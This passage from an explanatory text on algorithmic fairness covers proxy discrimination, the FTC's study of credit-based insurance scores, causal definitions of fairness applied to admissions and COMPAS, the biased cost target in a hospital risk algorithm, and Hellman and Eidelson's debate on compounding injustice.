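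The height-only model gives tall people 17 points, of which 12 come from the link between height and sex. Training with sex as an input separates those 12 points from the effect of height itself. The method then scores every applicant using the average value for sex, which is halfway between man and woman because half the applicants are men. This adds the same 10 points to everyone's score. Dropping height would also remove the proxy effect, but the employer would no longer know who can reach the shelves.

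The remaining 3-point gap exists because height itself is useful and men are taller on average. The method does not determine whether that gap is acceptable. It also does not correct for unfair records of who succeeded, or for other missing facts that height may stand in for. Predictions become somewhat less accurate because the employer no longer uses the link between sex and strength, even indirectly.

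Setting race to its average is least reliable as a remedy when another variable matches race so closely that either would predict the outcome equally well, because some training methods then split the weight between them. Tschantz notes that ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, can give each variable half. The remedy would then leave half of the effect in the proxy. It also requires data on race, which many lenders may not collect.

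### Credit scores and car insurance, 2007

US car insurers have used credit histories since the 1990s to predict how much a customer will claim. In 2003 Congress asked whether these scores were a proxy for race, and the Federal Trade Commission answered in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). The study used policies from 2000 and 2001. According to the trade publication insideARM, they came from five insurers with 27% of the market.

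The median Black customer was at the 23rd percentile of all scores and the median Hispanic customer at the 32nd, compared with the 54th for white customers and the 52nd for Asian customers. Controlling for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised the Black and Hispanic medians by only four or five percentile points.

The FTC first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial group. The scores did, so they could not have been working only as a proxy for race. It then checked whether claims differed between groups with the other risk factors held fixed, because a proxy for race would help predict claims only if they did. For collision cover, insurers paid out 43% more on Black customers and 33% more on Hispanic customers than on white customers. The differences were similar for injuries to other people and larger for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. For damage to other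 people's property, only Asian customers had significantly higher claims, and their scores were about average.

The last step was to add race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model and see how much the weight on the scores fell. The table compares predicted claims for customers in the lowest and highest tenths of scores.

| Type of cover | Without race, ethnicity and income | With them |
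|---|---|---|
| Injury to other people | 2.20 times as high | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The scores showed no proxy effect for damage to other people's property. The figures for comprehensive coverage probably exaggerate the proxy effect, because the FTC had no good measure of how theft varies between neighbourhoods, and race may have been standing in for location.

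To show how scores might affect what customers pay, the FTC calculated how much using them changed each group's predicted claims. With the ordinary weights, scores raised predicted claims by 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers. The FTC also did the calculation with weights from the model that included race, leaving out the estimated effects of race itself, much as Pope and Sydnor would later recommend. With these corrected weights, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The proxy effect was therefore about a ninth of the total increase for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers. Some standard rating factors, such as how long someone had been with the insurer, had proportionally similar or larger proxy effects.

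The Federal Trade Commission also tried to build a fairer score. When it controlled for race while choosing the variables, 13 of the 15 were the same as in a model built without regard to race, and the gaps between groups hardly changed. Building the score with data from white customers only had much the same result. Choosing variables that only weakly predicted race reduced the gaps, cutting the share of Black customers in the lowest tenth of scores from 27% to 14%, but that score was much worse at predicting claims.

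One commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the integrity of the data. The study also had only the median income of each neighbourhood, not individual incomes. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that people with low incomes might be more likely to claim for small losses, in which case the scores could partly be a proxy for income. They think the available evidence better supports the explanation that credit scores reflect how careful people are, but the FTC did not find enough evidence to choose between the explanations.

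Consumer groups were unhappy with the emphasis on prediction. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its own findings about the effect on minorities. Removing the proxy effect would not have addressed that objection, because almost nine-tenths of the increase for Black customers would have remained.

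## Which causal routes from group to outcome are acceptable

Whether the Federal Trade Commission's critics were right depends on why Black customers had lower credit scores and which of those reasons an insurer may act on. Some researchers try to make this question precise by drawing causal diagrams of the routes by which group membership affects a decision. They mark each route as acceptable or not, then measure or block the unacceptable ones.

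### Resolving variables and proxies

The two starting points that Kilbertus and colleagues describe, the skeptic's and the benevolent observer's, each come with a test.

The skeptic looks for *unresolved discrimination*. A score has it if a chain of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable (one whose influence people accept). At Berkeley, a skeptic who accepts department choice as resolving would object only to the direct arrow from sex to admission, while one who accepts no resolving variables would also object to the route through department choice.

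The benevolent observer looks for *proxy discrimination*. Here a proxy is a variable that the attribute affects and that people think should not influence the decision, such as a name. A score *R* is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy *P* to a different value would not change the distribution of scores:

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*)) for all *p* and *p′*.

The "do" means that somebody sets the value, as an experimenter would by changing the name on an application. Comparing people who already have different names is different, because they may also differ in other ways.

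The two tests give different results for variables that nobody has labelled. Suppose sex affects people's hobbies and a hiring model uses hobbies. The skeptic objects unless somebody has justified hobbies as a criterion, while the benevolent observer objects only if somebody has shown that they are a proxy.

### Two worlds with the same records

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that recorded data cannot in general reveal unresolved discrimination by constructing two worlds that produce identical records. In a hiring version, an employer has two numbers for each applicant, a qualification and a reference, and wants to predict who will succeed.

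- **Qualification causes success.** Group membership affects the qualification, and the qualification alone determines the chance of success. The reference is the qualification with the group's effect subtracted.
- **Group causes success by another route.** Group membership affects success without passing through the qualification. The reference reflects success plus random error, and the qualification on file is the reference with a bonus for one group and a deduction for the other.

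With the numbers in the proof, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other succeed in both worlds, and every table an auditor could make would be the same. The most accurate score equals the qualification in both. If everyone accepts the qualification as resolving, then in the world where the qualification causes success, the group affects the score only by an accepted route. In the other world, the same score is really the sum of the reference and group membership, so the group affects it by routes nobody has accepted.

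The records match only because the effects balance exactly, and statisticians often assume that such coincidences don't happen. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that these coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors. Even without them, data can usually only narrow down the possible diagrams. An auditor needs other evidence, such as the order of events or the results of an experiment, to choose among those that remain.

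### Cancelling a proxy

Deleting a proxy from a model's inputs is enough if it has not affected any of the other inputs. If it has, deleting it can make the problem impossible to fix. Kilbertus and colleagues show this with a linear example. Let *G* be group membership, *P* a proxy and *X* another fact about the person:

- *P* = *αG* + noise
- *X* = *γG* + *βP* + noise
- Score: *R* = *pP* + *xX*

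The designer chooses the weights *p* and *x*. Substituting the equation for *X* into the score gives

*R* = (*p* + *xβ*)*P* + *xγG* + *x* × noise.

Setting *P* to a different value leaves the score unchanged only if *p* + *xβ* = 0. With *p* = −*xβ*, the score is *x*(*X* − *βP*), which is the other fact with the proxy's influence removed, multiplied by *x*.

Suppose a delivery company ranks its drivers by customer ratings, and customers take off 0.3 stars when a driver's name sounds foreign. A driver with such a name has a rating of 4.3, and another driver has a 4.6. Their ratings would have been equal if customers had ignored names. If the company removes names from its data, it has to rank the second driver higher, because the prejudice is already in the ratings. It can add the 0.3 stars back if it keeps the names. Without them, the company can keep the prejudice out of its ranking only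 by ignoring the ratings, which also discards what they show about good driving.

In this repair, the designer corrects another variable that the proxy has already distorted, whereas Pope and Sydnor's method stops a variable from gaining predictive power by standing in for race or sex.

The designer needs to know *β* but can't get it by comparing average ratings. Suppose foreign-born drivers lose another 0.2 stars because dispatchers give them busier routes (*γ* = −0.2), and that they make up 90% of the drivers with foreign-sounding names and 10% of the rest. The average ratings of drivers with and without such names then differ by 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.46 stars. Adding back 0.46 stars would overcorrect for the effect of the names. This is omitted-variable bias again, and the company could avoid it by comparing names among drivers of the same origin, or by showing customers randomly chosen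 names.

Even the correct repair doesn't restore the 0.2 stars that foreign-born drivers lose to busier routes, because the benevolent observer allows any influence that doesn't pass through the proxy. A skeptic who accepts experience as a resolving variable, but not the direct effect of origin on ratings, would want to remove that loss too. Kilbertus and colleagues find that a model without access to the protected attribute cannot in general remove the unresolved influence without also removing the part that experience justifies. If the model could use origin, the company could add 0.2 stars for each foreign-born driver. The skeptic's repair is therefore the one most likely to conflict with laws against using protected attributes.

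### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from the individual. A prediction is *counterfactually fair* if the same person would have had the same chance of each prediction in a world where they belonged to another group. For someone with features *x* in group *g*, this means

P(*Ŷ* if *G* were *g* | *x*, *g*) = P(*Ŷ* if *G* were *g′* | *x*, *g*),

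where *Ŷ* is the prediction. The analyst checks this in three steps. Suppose a law-school applicant scores 150 on the admission test, and the causal model says that belonging to the applicant's group lowers scores by 5.

1. Infer the background factors that don't depend on the group. Here they would produce a score of 155 without the group's effect.
2. Change the applicant's group.
3. Recalculate everything the group affects, which raises the score to 155.

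The prediction changes between the two worlds if it is based on the raw score, but not if it is based on the background factors. In general, any prediction that uses only variables the protected attribute does not affect is counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues use an example from car insurance to show how leaving race out of a model can create unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that can't observe aggression and doesn't record race will charge more for red cars and so overcharge that group. Including race in a linear model lets the insurer separate the effect of aggression on car preference from the effect of race.

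They also tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and admission-test scores. They assumed that race and sex affect all three, so they could not use any of the recorded facts directly. One of their models inferred each student's unobserved "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. Another subtracted the estimated effects of race and sex from each student's college grades and test score, and used what was left.

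| Model | Typical error in predicted grades |
|---|---|
| All facts, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Race and sex subtracted from grades and scores | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were only 5% to 6% larger than those of the most accurate model. But we can't conclude from this that the fair models measured merit correctly, because they are built on the assumption that knowledge doesn't depend on race. If unequal schooling has left some students knowing less, that assumption is false, though someone might still defend the models as a way of compensating those students.

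Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not confirm which set correctly describes what would have happened to a particular person. They recommend treating any such causal model as provisional.

The definition is also very demanding. If employers discriminate against a group, its members may default more often because they are out of work. Even a perfect forecast of who will default would then fail the test, because group membership is one of the causes of default. A lender might reply that it has to make loans in the world as it is. To accommodate that objection, an analyst has to judge separately whether each causal route from group to outcome is acceptable.

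### One route at a time

A *path-specific effect* is the change in an outcome when the protected attribute changes along one chosen route and keeps its original value along every other. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with college admissions. Race affects the educational opportunities an applicant has had. Those opportunities affect academic preparation, which improves test scores, and also affect scores directly, for example through test coaching.

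Suppose a test score is the sum of preparation and coaching, and take an applicant whose race has limited both.

| | Preparation | Coaching | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Race changed along the coaching route only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Race changed along both routes | 70 | 10 | 80 |

The path-specific effect through coaching is 10 points, half of the total. A college that accepts differences in preparation but not in coaching would want to treat this applicant no worse than if the score were 70. Counterfactual fairness would require the college to disregard the difference between 60 and 80.

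The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) sorts the routes from attribute to outcome into direct routes, routes through an explanatory variable such as education, and routes through a proxy such as a variable used for redlining. Direct discrimination is the effect along the direct route, and indirect discrimination is the effect through proxies. Calculating these effects does not determine whether education should count as an explanatory variable or a proxy.

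In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) add a limit on the acceptable routes. They divide a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part comes from traits that vary with group membership but aren't caused by it, such as age when one group happens to be younger. Someone then decides which parts count as *business necessity*, the legal term for a justification based on the needs of the job or business.

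- If a route is not a business necessity, its effect on the prediction must be zero.
- If it is, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the real outcome.

The second rule is much like Ayres's cap on the weight of a factor. An employer who is allowed to consider education may weigh it only by how much it actually contributes to performance.

The choice of routes also connects two common statistical standards. *Statistical parity* means that the groups have the same distribution of predictions, and *predictive parity* means that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If outcomes differ between the groups, a prediction can't satisfy both standards except in special cases. Plečko and Bareinboim show that accepting no routes leads to statistical parity, accepting all of them leads to predictive parity, and other choices fall in between.

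### A criminal risk score

Using data from Broward County, Florida, they applied these rules to COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether a person will reoffend. This table restates their results as how many percentage points higher the figures were for non-white people than for white people.

| Route from race | Actual reoffending | COMPAS prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
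| Through juvenile record, prior offences and current charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Age and sex (spurious) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 |

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that accepts only differences due to age and sex. COMPAS would pass on that route, because the difference between 3.2 and 3.8 could easily be due to chance, but it would fail on the other two. If the court also accepted differences due to criminal records, it would allow 5.1 points on that route instead of none, but COMPAS's 7.7 would still look too high.

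The direct route fails whichever way the court labels it, since 6.0 is neither zero nor close to −0.1. This does not prove that the software used race, because "direct" here means any route that the diagram leaves out, and COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers that are missing from these data. An auditor who added those answers to the diagram might move some of the 6 points to an indirect route, and would then have to decide whether that route was acceptable.

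Legal categories alone do not settle these choices. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets disparate treatment as the direct effect and notes that disparate impact may cover any of the three parts, except for effects excused by business necessity. A court would still have to decide what counts as a business necessity.

### Policies that nobody prefers

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to using causal definitions of fairness as rules for decisions. In a simulation with 100,000 college applicants, they identified the best admissions policy for each of several such definitions, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness. In every case, another policy would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

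They then proved that this result extends beyond the simulation. For almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense, if a policy satisfies path-specific fairness, there is an alternative that is better by the standards of everyone who cares about graduation and is neutral or positive about diversity. This doesn't mean that every applicant or group does worse under the fair policy, since some people who are unlikely to graduate would gain from it.

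In their example, path-specific fairness requires the college to admit applicants by lottery. Suppose high scorers from group A have the best chance of admission, at 90%. The rule requires this to equal the average chance they would have had as members of group B. As members of B, some would have scored high and others low, because race affects different people's scores differently. Nobody has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if every possible score in group B brings a 90% chance. Low scorers in group A would therefore also have had a 90% chance as members of B, so the rule requires the college to give them the same chance as everyone else. The actual chance depends on the number of places. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could treat people of different ages differently but would still have to ignore their scores.

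Defenders of causal fairness can reply that the lottery does not follow if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, because the college can then set cut-offs that differ by that amount. The law-school model that subtracted the effects of race and sex makes this assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider it unrealistic, since race probably affects people's scores in complicated ways. Some versions of path-specific fairness also avoid the lottery by comparing broader categories of people instead of everyone with the same race and score, but the proof that almost everyone would prefer another policy usually still applies to them.

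A more basic reply is that the proof counts only graduation and diversity. Someone who believes an applicant has a right not to lose a place because of unequal coaching may be willing to see fewer students graduate to protect that right. The better alternatives in the simulation also use different cut-offs for each race, which US universities are no longer allowed to do. Even so, the result is a strong argument against adopting a causal definition just because it sounds fair, without first working out whom the resulting policy would admit.

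### Changing one thing at a time

All these calculations assume that an analyst can change one arrow in the diagram without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this assumption *modularity* and argue that it fails for sex and race, which was also their objection to the Berkeley diagram. If women and men had always applied to mathematics equally, the category of sex itself would be different, and a committee might react differently to "female" on a form. An estimate that blocks the route through department but keeps the committee's current reaction may therefore describe an incoherent world.

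Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong because sex is connected to so many other things, such as careers and expectations. They argue that an analyst who separates a direct effect of sex from those connections removes the reason for objecting to that effect. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category, to help people discuss which ways of acting on it are wrong.

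Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" can be shorthand for a set of more specific changes. For example, researchers can change how employers perceive an applicant's race by randomly assigning names to job applications. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly prefer to imagine changing a proxy, which people can actually do.

This reply works well for decisions made from a file. An employer who calls back fewer applicants with typically Black names is treating applications unequally, whatever race consists of. The reply works less well for routes through schooling or choice of career, where the hypothetical change of race would have to begin at birth and no experiment can imitate it. For these routes, a figure such as the 5.1 points in the table may still usefully describe where a gap arises, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened to the same people if they had belonged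 to another race.

### Competing diagrams

Analysts who accept causal diagrams may still draw different ones. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three standard programs for discovering causal structure on the same US census records, which researchers often use to test fairness methods. The outcome was whether a person earned more than $50,000.

| Program | Routes from sex to income | Routes from race to income |
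|---|---|---|
| PC | Direct, and through marital status, type of employer, working hours and others | Not discussed |
| GES | Direct | None |
| FCI | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Zanna and colleagues point out that the GES result shows only that this program found no route from race to income among the recorded variables. An auditor who used only GES might report that race does not affect income, even though the records contain nothing about inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, for instance.

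The comparison probably exaggerates how much human experts would disagree. A researcher who knows something about the labour market can rule out many diagrams that a program considers. But experts can't always rule out hidden causes, as the dispute over applicants' state of residence at Berkeley shows. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* offers a partial remedy. Analysts can calculate how unfair a supposedly fair model would become if a hidden cause of a given strength existed, then report whether a plausible one would overturn their conclusion.

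Zanna and colleagues recommend attaching a record, called a Causal Card, to each fairness claim. The card lists the diagrams the analysts considered, the assumptions that matter and what the data omit, and classifies the claim as stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. They also separate uncertainty about whether a route exists from disagreement about whether it is acceptable, since better evidence may resolve the uncertainty without settling the disagreement.

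Criminal records are an example of that disagreement. The court imagined by Plečko and Bareinboim accepted age as a reason for racial differences in risk scores, but not criminal records. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) also uses COMPAS, but treats the number of prior offences as a business necessity and age as a protected attribute. The two teams could agree on every arrow in the causal diagram and every number, and still reach opposite verdicts on the same software. Drawing the diagram helps them see exactly where they disagree, but they need a moral argument to decide whether a court may hold someone's record against them when race has helped to shape it.

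## Past injustice in the data

A criminal record can reflect injustice in two ways. The police may have arrested someone for conduct that they ignore in other neighbourhoods, so the record exaggerates how that person differs from others. Or the record may be accurate, but the person may have turned to crime after unjust treatment denied them other ways of earning a living. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that fairness researchers have concentrated on injustice that makes data inaccurate and neglected injustice that causes the disadvantages that accurate data describe. Better information can correct an inaccurate record, but it doesn't help someone whose low income or poor schooling is already recorded accurately.

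### Predicting cost instead of need

Inaccuracy does the most damage in a model's *target*, the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict. The best-known example comes from health care. Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. This help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used program gave to 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

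The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

The program did not use race. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people need more expensive care. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently or have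 lost their trust.

As a forecast of cost, the program was fair to both groups. Among patients with a median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. An auditor would have found nothing wrong by comparing the scores with later spending or by using risk-adjusted regression with cost as the outcome.

### More data about the wrong thing

To see whether more covariates would have helped, suppose that each chronic condition adds $1,000 to a patient's yearly costs. Suppose also that half of all patients have poor access to care, however ill they are, and that they cost $1,800 less per year than equally ill patients with better access.

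| | Conditions | Access to care | Actual cost | Predicted from conditions alone | Predicted from conditions and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 5 | Poor | $3,200 | $4,100 | $3,200 |
| Second patient | 4 | Good | $4,000 | $3,100 | $4,000 |

A model given only each patient's number of conditions subtracts $900, the average effect of poor access, from everyone's predicted costs. It mispredicts both patients' costs but ranks the sicker one first. Once the developers add information that reveals access, such as past spending or distance from a clinic, the model predicts both costs perfectly and ranks the healthier patient first.

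Some new facts would improve the ranking, such as blood test results, which give evidence of illness whichever target the developers choose. But a model trained on cost will use any fact that predicts spending, including facts that show who has trouble getting treated. Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank Black patients as healthier than they are, by the equivalent of $1,801 in spending. The real program already had detailed records of each patient's past costs, diagnoses and medications.

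### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many more Black patients the hospital should have selected. In the group above the cut-off, they replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to match that figure, because the researchers made the swaps using illnesses that a model would have had to predict.

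They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. This table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. About 12% of all the patients were Black.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of everyone's costs | Their share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
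| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, and the new model was still fairly good at finding expensive patients. Even that share may be too low, because a chronic condition is counted only after someone diagnoses it, and the count may therefore miss conditions in people who seldom see a doctor.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then used the same inputs to predict a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%.

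Human review had not solved the problem. Doctors made the final decision about whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Police and courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records mostly show whom the police caught. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. The police patrol one heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but only a quarter of the offenders in the other, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model trained to predict arrests will rate people in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as dangerous, and next year's arrests will seem to confirm this. If the police then move more patrols there, the gap in arrest rates will grow.

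Hellman points out that arrest figures overstate the relationship between race and crime where the police watch Black people more closely than white people. The size of the error probably depends on the offence. Victims usually report a robbery, but the police find most drug possession by searching people, so arrests for possession depend more on whom the police choose to search.

Many models also use past arrests as an input. In a 2020 comment for *Nature*, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus write that biased records can leave researchers with a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping data they know to be biased. Developers could avoid that choice if they had a good record of actual offending to use as the target, because a model could then learn that an arrest in a heavily patrolled area is weaker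 evidence of offending. The hospital had something like this because its files contained diagnoses as well as bills, but the police have no record of the crimes they failed to notice.

### Recovering the deserved decision

Statisticians can sometimes estimate what a biased record would have looked like without the bias. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, treat each recorded decision as a faulty measurement of the decision that the person deserved. For employers who favour white applicants, their method assumes that

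- among applicants with the same qualifications, race makes no difference to who deserves a callback;
- the bias runs in one direction, so no Black applicant gets an undeserved callback and no white applicant an undeserved refusal;
- some recorded fact, such as the quality of the résumé, affects who deserves a callback but not how strongly employers discriminate.

Suppose these are the callback rates.

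| | Weak résumé | Strong résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10% | 20% |
| White applicants | 28% | 46% |

Black applicants lose the same share of their deserved callbacks to discrimination whether their résumés are weak or strong. Employers called back 20% of the strong Black applicants and 10% of the weak ones, so strong applicants must deserve a callback twice as often as weak ones. Favouritism likewise spares white applicants the same share of their deserved refusals whether their résumés are weak or strong. Employers refused 54% of the strong white applicants and 72% of the weak ones, so strong applicants must deserve a refusal three-quarters as often as weak ones. Both conditions hold only if 20% of weak applicants and 40% of strong ones deserve a callback. Employers therefore rejected half of the deserving Black applicants and called back a tenth of the undeserving white ones.

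Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent 4,870 made-up résumés to employers. Applicants with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with Black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 1.6% of the decisions were undeserved. Most of these were refusals of Black applicants, and discrimination was especially strong for sales representative jobs.

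They also compared their corrected model with ordinary models trained on the employers' actual decisions. Among the Black applicants whom the corrected model would call back, an ordinary model that used race would reject 65%. Removing race from its inputs reduced that to 34%, which undid only part of the harm of training on biased decisions.

The method estimates the callbacks applicants "deserved" by starting from what employers did and removing the estimated racial bias. It doesn't correct employers' other misjudgments, so if they overvalue university degrees in everyone, graduates will still appear to deserve more callbacks. The results would also be wrong if a strong résumé made employers less prejudiced. Zhang and colleagues provide ways to check how much violating each assumption would matter, and find that mild violations change the results little.

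The method also takes people's circumstances as given. In the paper's example of a bank loan, the deserved decision depends on facts such as income, debts and missed payments. If an employer underpays a woman because of her sex, the data on her low income is accurate, and under this method she deserves less credit because of it.

### Compounding an injustice

That woman is Hellman's example of an injustice that accurate data cannot cure. In the version reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a summary of a talk Hellman gave in 2020, a lender refuses her a loan because of her low income and not because of her sex. Hellman's argument that the lender still has a reason not to refuse her goes like this:

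1. Her employer wronged her by paying her less because she is a woman.
2. Her income is low as a result.
3. The lender refuses her because of her low income, and so acts on an effect of that wrong.
4. The refusal makes her worse off, which adds to the harm of the wrong.
5. To add to the harm of an injustice by acting on the injustice or its effects is to *compound* it.
6. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
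7. So the lender has a moral reason not to refuse her.

Making a victim worse off is not enough to compound an injustice. Benjamin Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts another of Hellman's examples, in which a business opens near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business adds to the victim's losses, but it compounds the injustice of the robbery only if its owner opened there because of the robbery or the trouble it caused.

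A lender rarely knows why someone's income is low. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely it is that injustice caused the low income, the stronger the reason not to refuse the loan.

More data may not help a lender avoid relying on the effects of past injustice. Hellman imagines Darnell, a Black man who earns little because of racial discrimination by employers. His lender knows that relying on income hurts Black applicants, so it switches to credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can lead to missed payments, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men who earn less are less likely to marry. The lender has replaced one effect of discrimination with three others. Hellman accepts that machine learning might find facts that predict repayment equally well and are less affected by injustice, but thinks developers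 would have to search for them deliberately.

Hellman concludes only that the lender has a reason not to use the information, and that the risk of default may outweigh it. She says this reason may matter only for people who just miss the cut-off. An outright ban would be absurd, because lenders could hardly use income at all, and employers could not turn down anyone whose bad school had left them without the necessary skills.

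Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die young, so life insurers have a financial reason to charge them more. Hellman thinks they should not, but she acknowledges that an insurer that absorbed the cost alone would lose business to its competitors. She therefore proposes a law that binds all insurers, and many US states have one.

### Is compounding a wrong of its own?

Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, agrees that accurate predictions can be morally troubling but rejects the sixth step. He thinks other considerations fully explain why Hellman's examples seem wrong, so the principle isn't needed to explain them.

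One is that her victims are already badly off through no fault of their own. That is a reason not to burden them further, but it applies just as much to someone who is poor because of a flood. (Hellman herself leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding misfortune.)

Another concern is what an action expresses. An insurer that treats abuse as just another pricing variable may seem to accept the abuse. Eidelson argues that this concern applies even when the action doesn't add to anyone's past injuries. Suppose an employer rejects a wealthy, recent African immigrant because of a generalisation about Black applicants that is true only because of American racism. She may have suffered little racial injustice herself, yet the decision seems objectionable in the same way.

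To see whether anything is left, Eidelson imagines a prison that bases early release on a personality test for violence. One prisoner fails because being abused as a child made him more violent. The prison would use the same test in a world without child abuse, so it is not exploiting the abuse or expressing acceptance of it. Eidelson thinks the prison owes this prisoner the same as any other who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation. The lender is in a similar position, because income would help predict repayment even if every employer paid women fairly.

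Eidelson denies that compounding gives the lender even a weak reason of its own, so this objection applies even though the principle is not a ban. Hellman answers more directly that a decision-maker who chooses criteria knowing about past injustice shares responsibility for how those criteria affect the victims. But the owner of the new business also chose a location knowing about the robbery. Hellman still has to explain why acting on an injustice's effects matters so much more than knowingly making them worse. In her published reply, which Eidelson quotes, she suggests that their intuitions may simply differ.

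### Looking at the pattern instead

Eidelson's alternative focuses on an inequality's future effects. He calls an inequality *patterned* when it follows a socially important trait such as race or sex, and argues that the pattern does harm beyond the inequality itself. If fewer members of a group have some skill, employers start to treat membership as a sign of lacking it, and members who expect rejection have less reason to acquire it, as in Patty and Penn's model of criminal records. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks spread each person's setbacks to others in the group. When a group carries a stigma, the public comes to see its disadvantages as normal and feels little urgency about them.

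Selecting people on merit tends to preserve the patterns left by past injustice, even if the selector knows exactly how well each person will do. Relying on imperfect predictions preserves them further, because the members of a disadvantaged group who would be among the best often look less promising beforehand than others who would do equally well.

The two accounts disagree about which refusals are troubling.

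| Person refused | Does it compound an injustice? | Does it add to patterned inequality? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a low income because her employer underpaid her for being a woman | Yes | Yes |
| A man with a low income because his employer cheated him of his wages | Yes | Not obviously |
| A woman who is too short for a needless height requirement | No | Yes |

Height requirements are a standard target of disparate-impact law, and Hellman acknowledges that her principle does not cover them. Eidelson's account fits that law better. It needs no evidence about how anyone became disadvantaged, because on that account a pattern of disadvantage would be just as harmful if it had arisen innocently.

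His account is less satisfying to the woman who wants the loan because, in his view, refusing her matters for its effect on society rather than as a wrong the lender does to her. Someone who thinks she has a personal complaint will want to keep something like Hellman's principle, and a lender can have both kinds of reason.

### The credit-score gap

Both accounts are relevant to the US mortgage data from 2018 and 2019, in which credit scores and the other facts on file explained most of the Black-white gap in denials. Some of the explained gap reflects poor data, since scores are noisier for minority applicants. But lenders do care about repayment, so their target is much closer to the right one than medical cost was. Better data would not remove the part of the gap caused by real differences in the risk of default.

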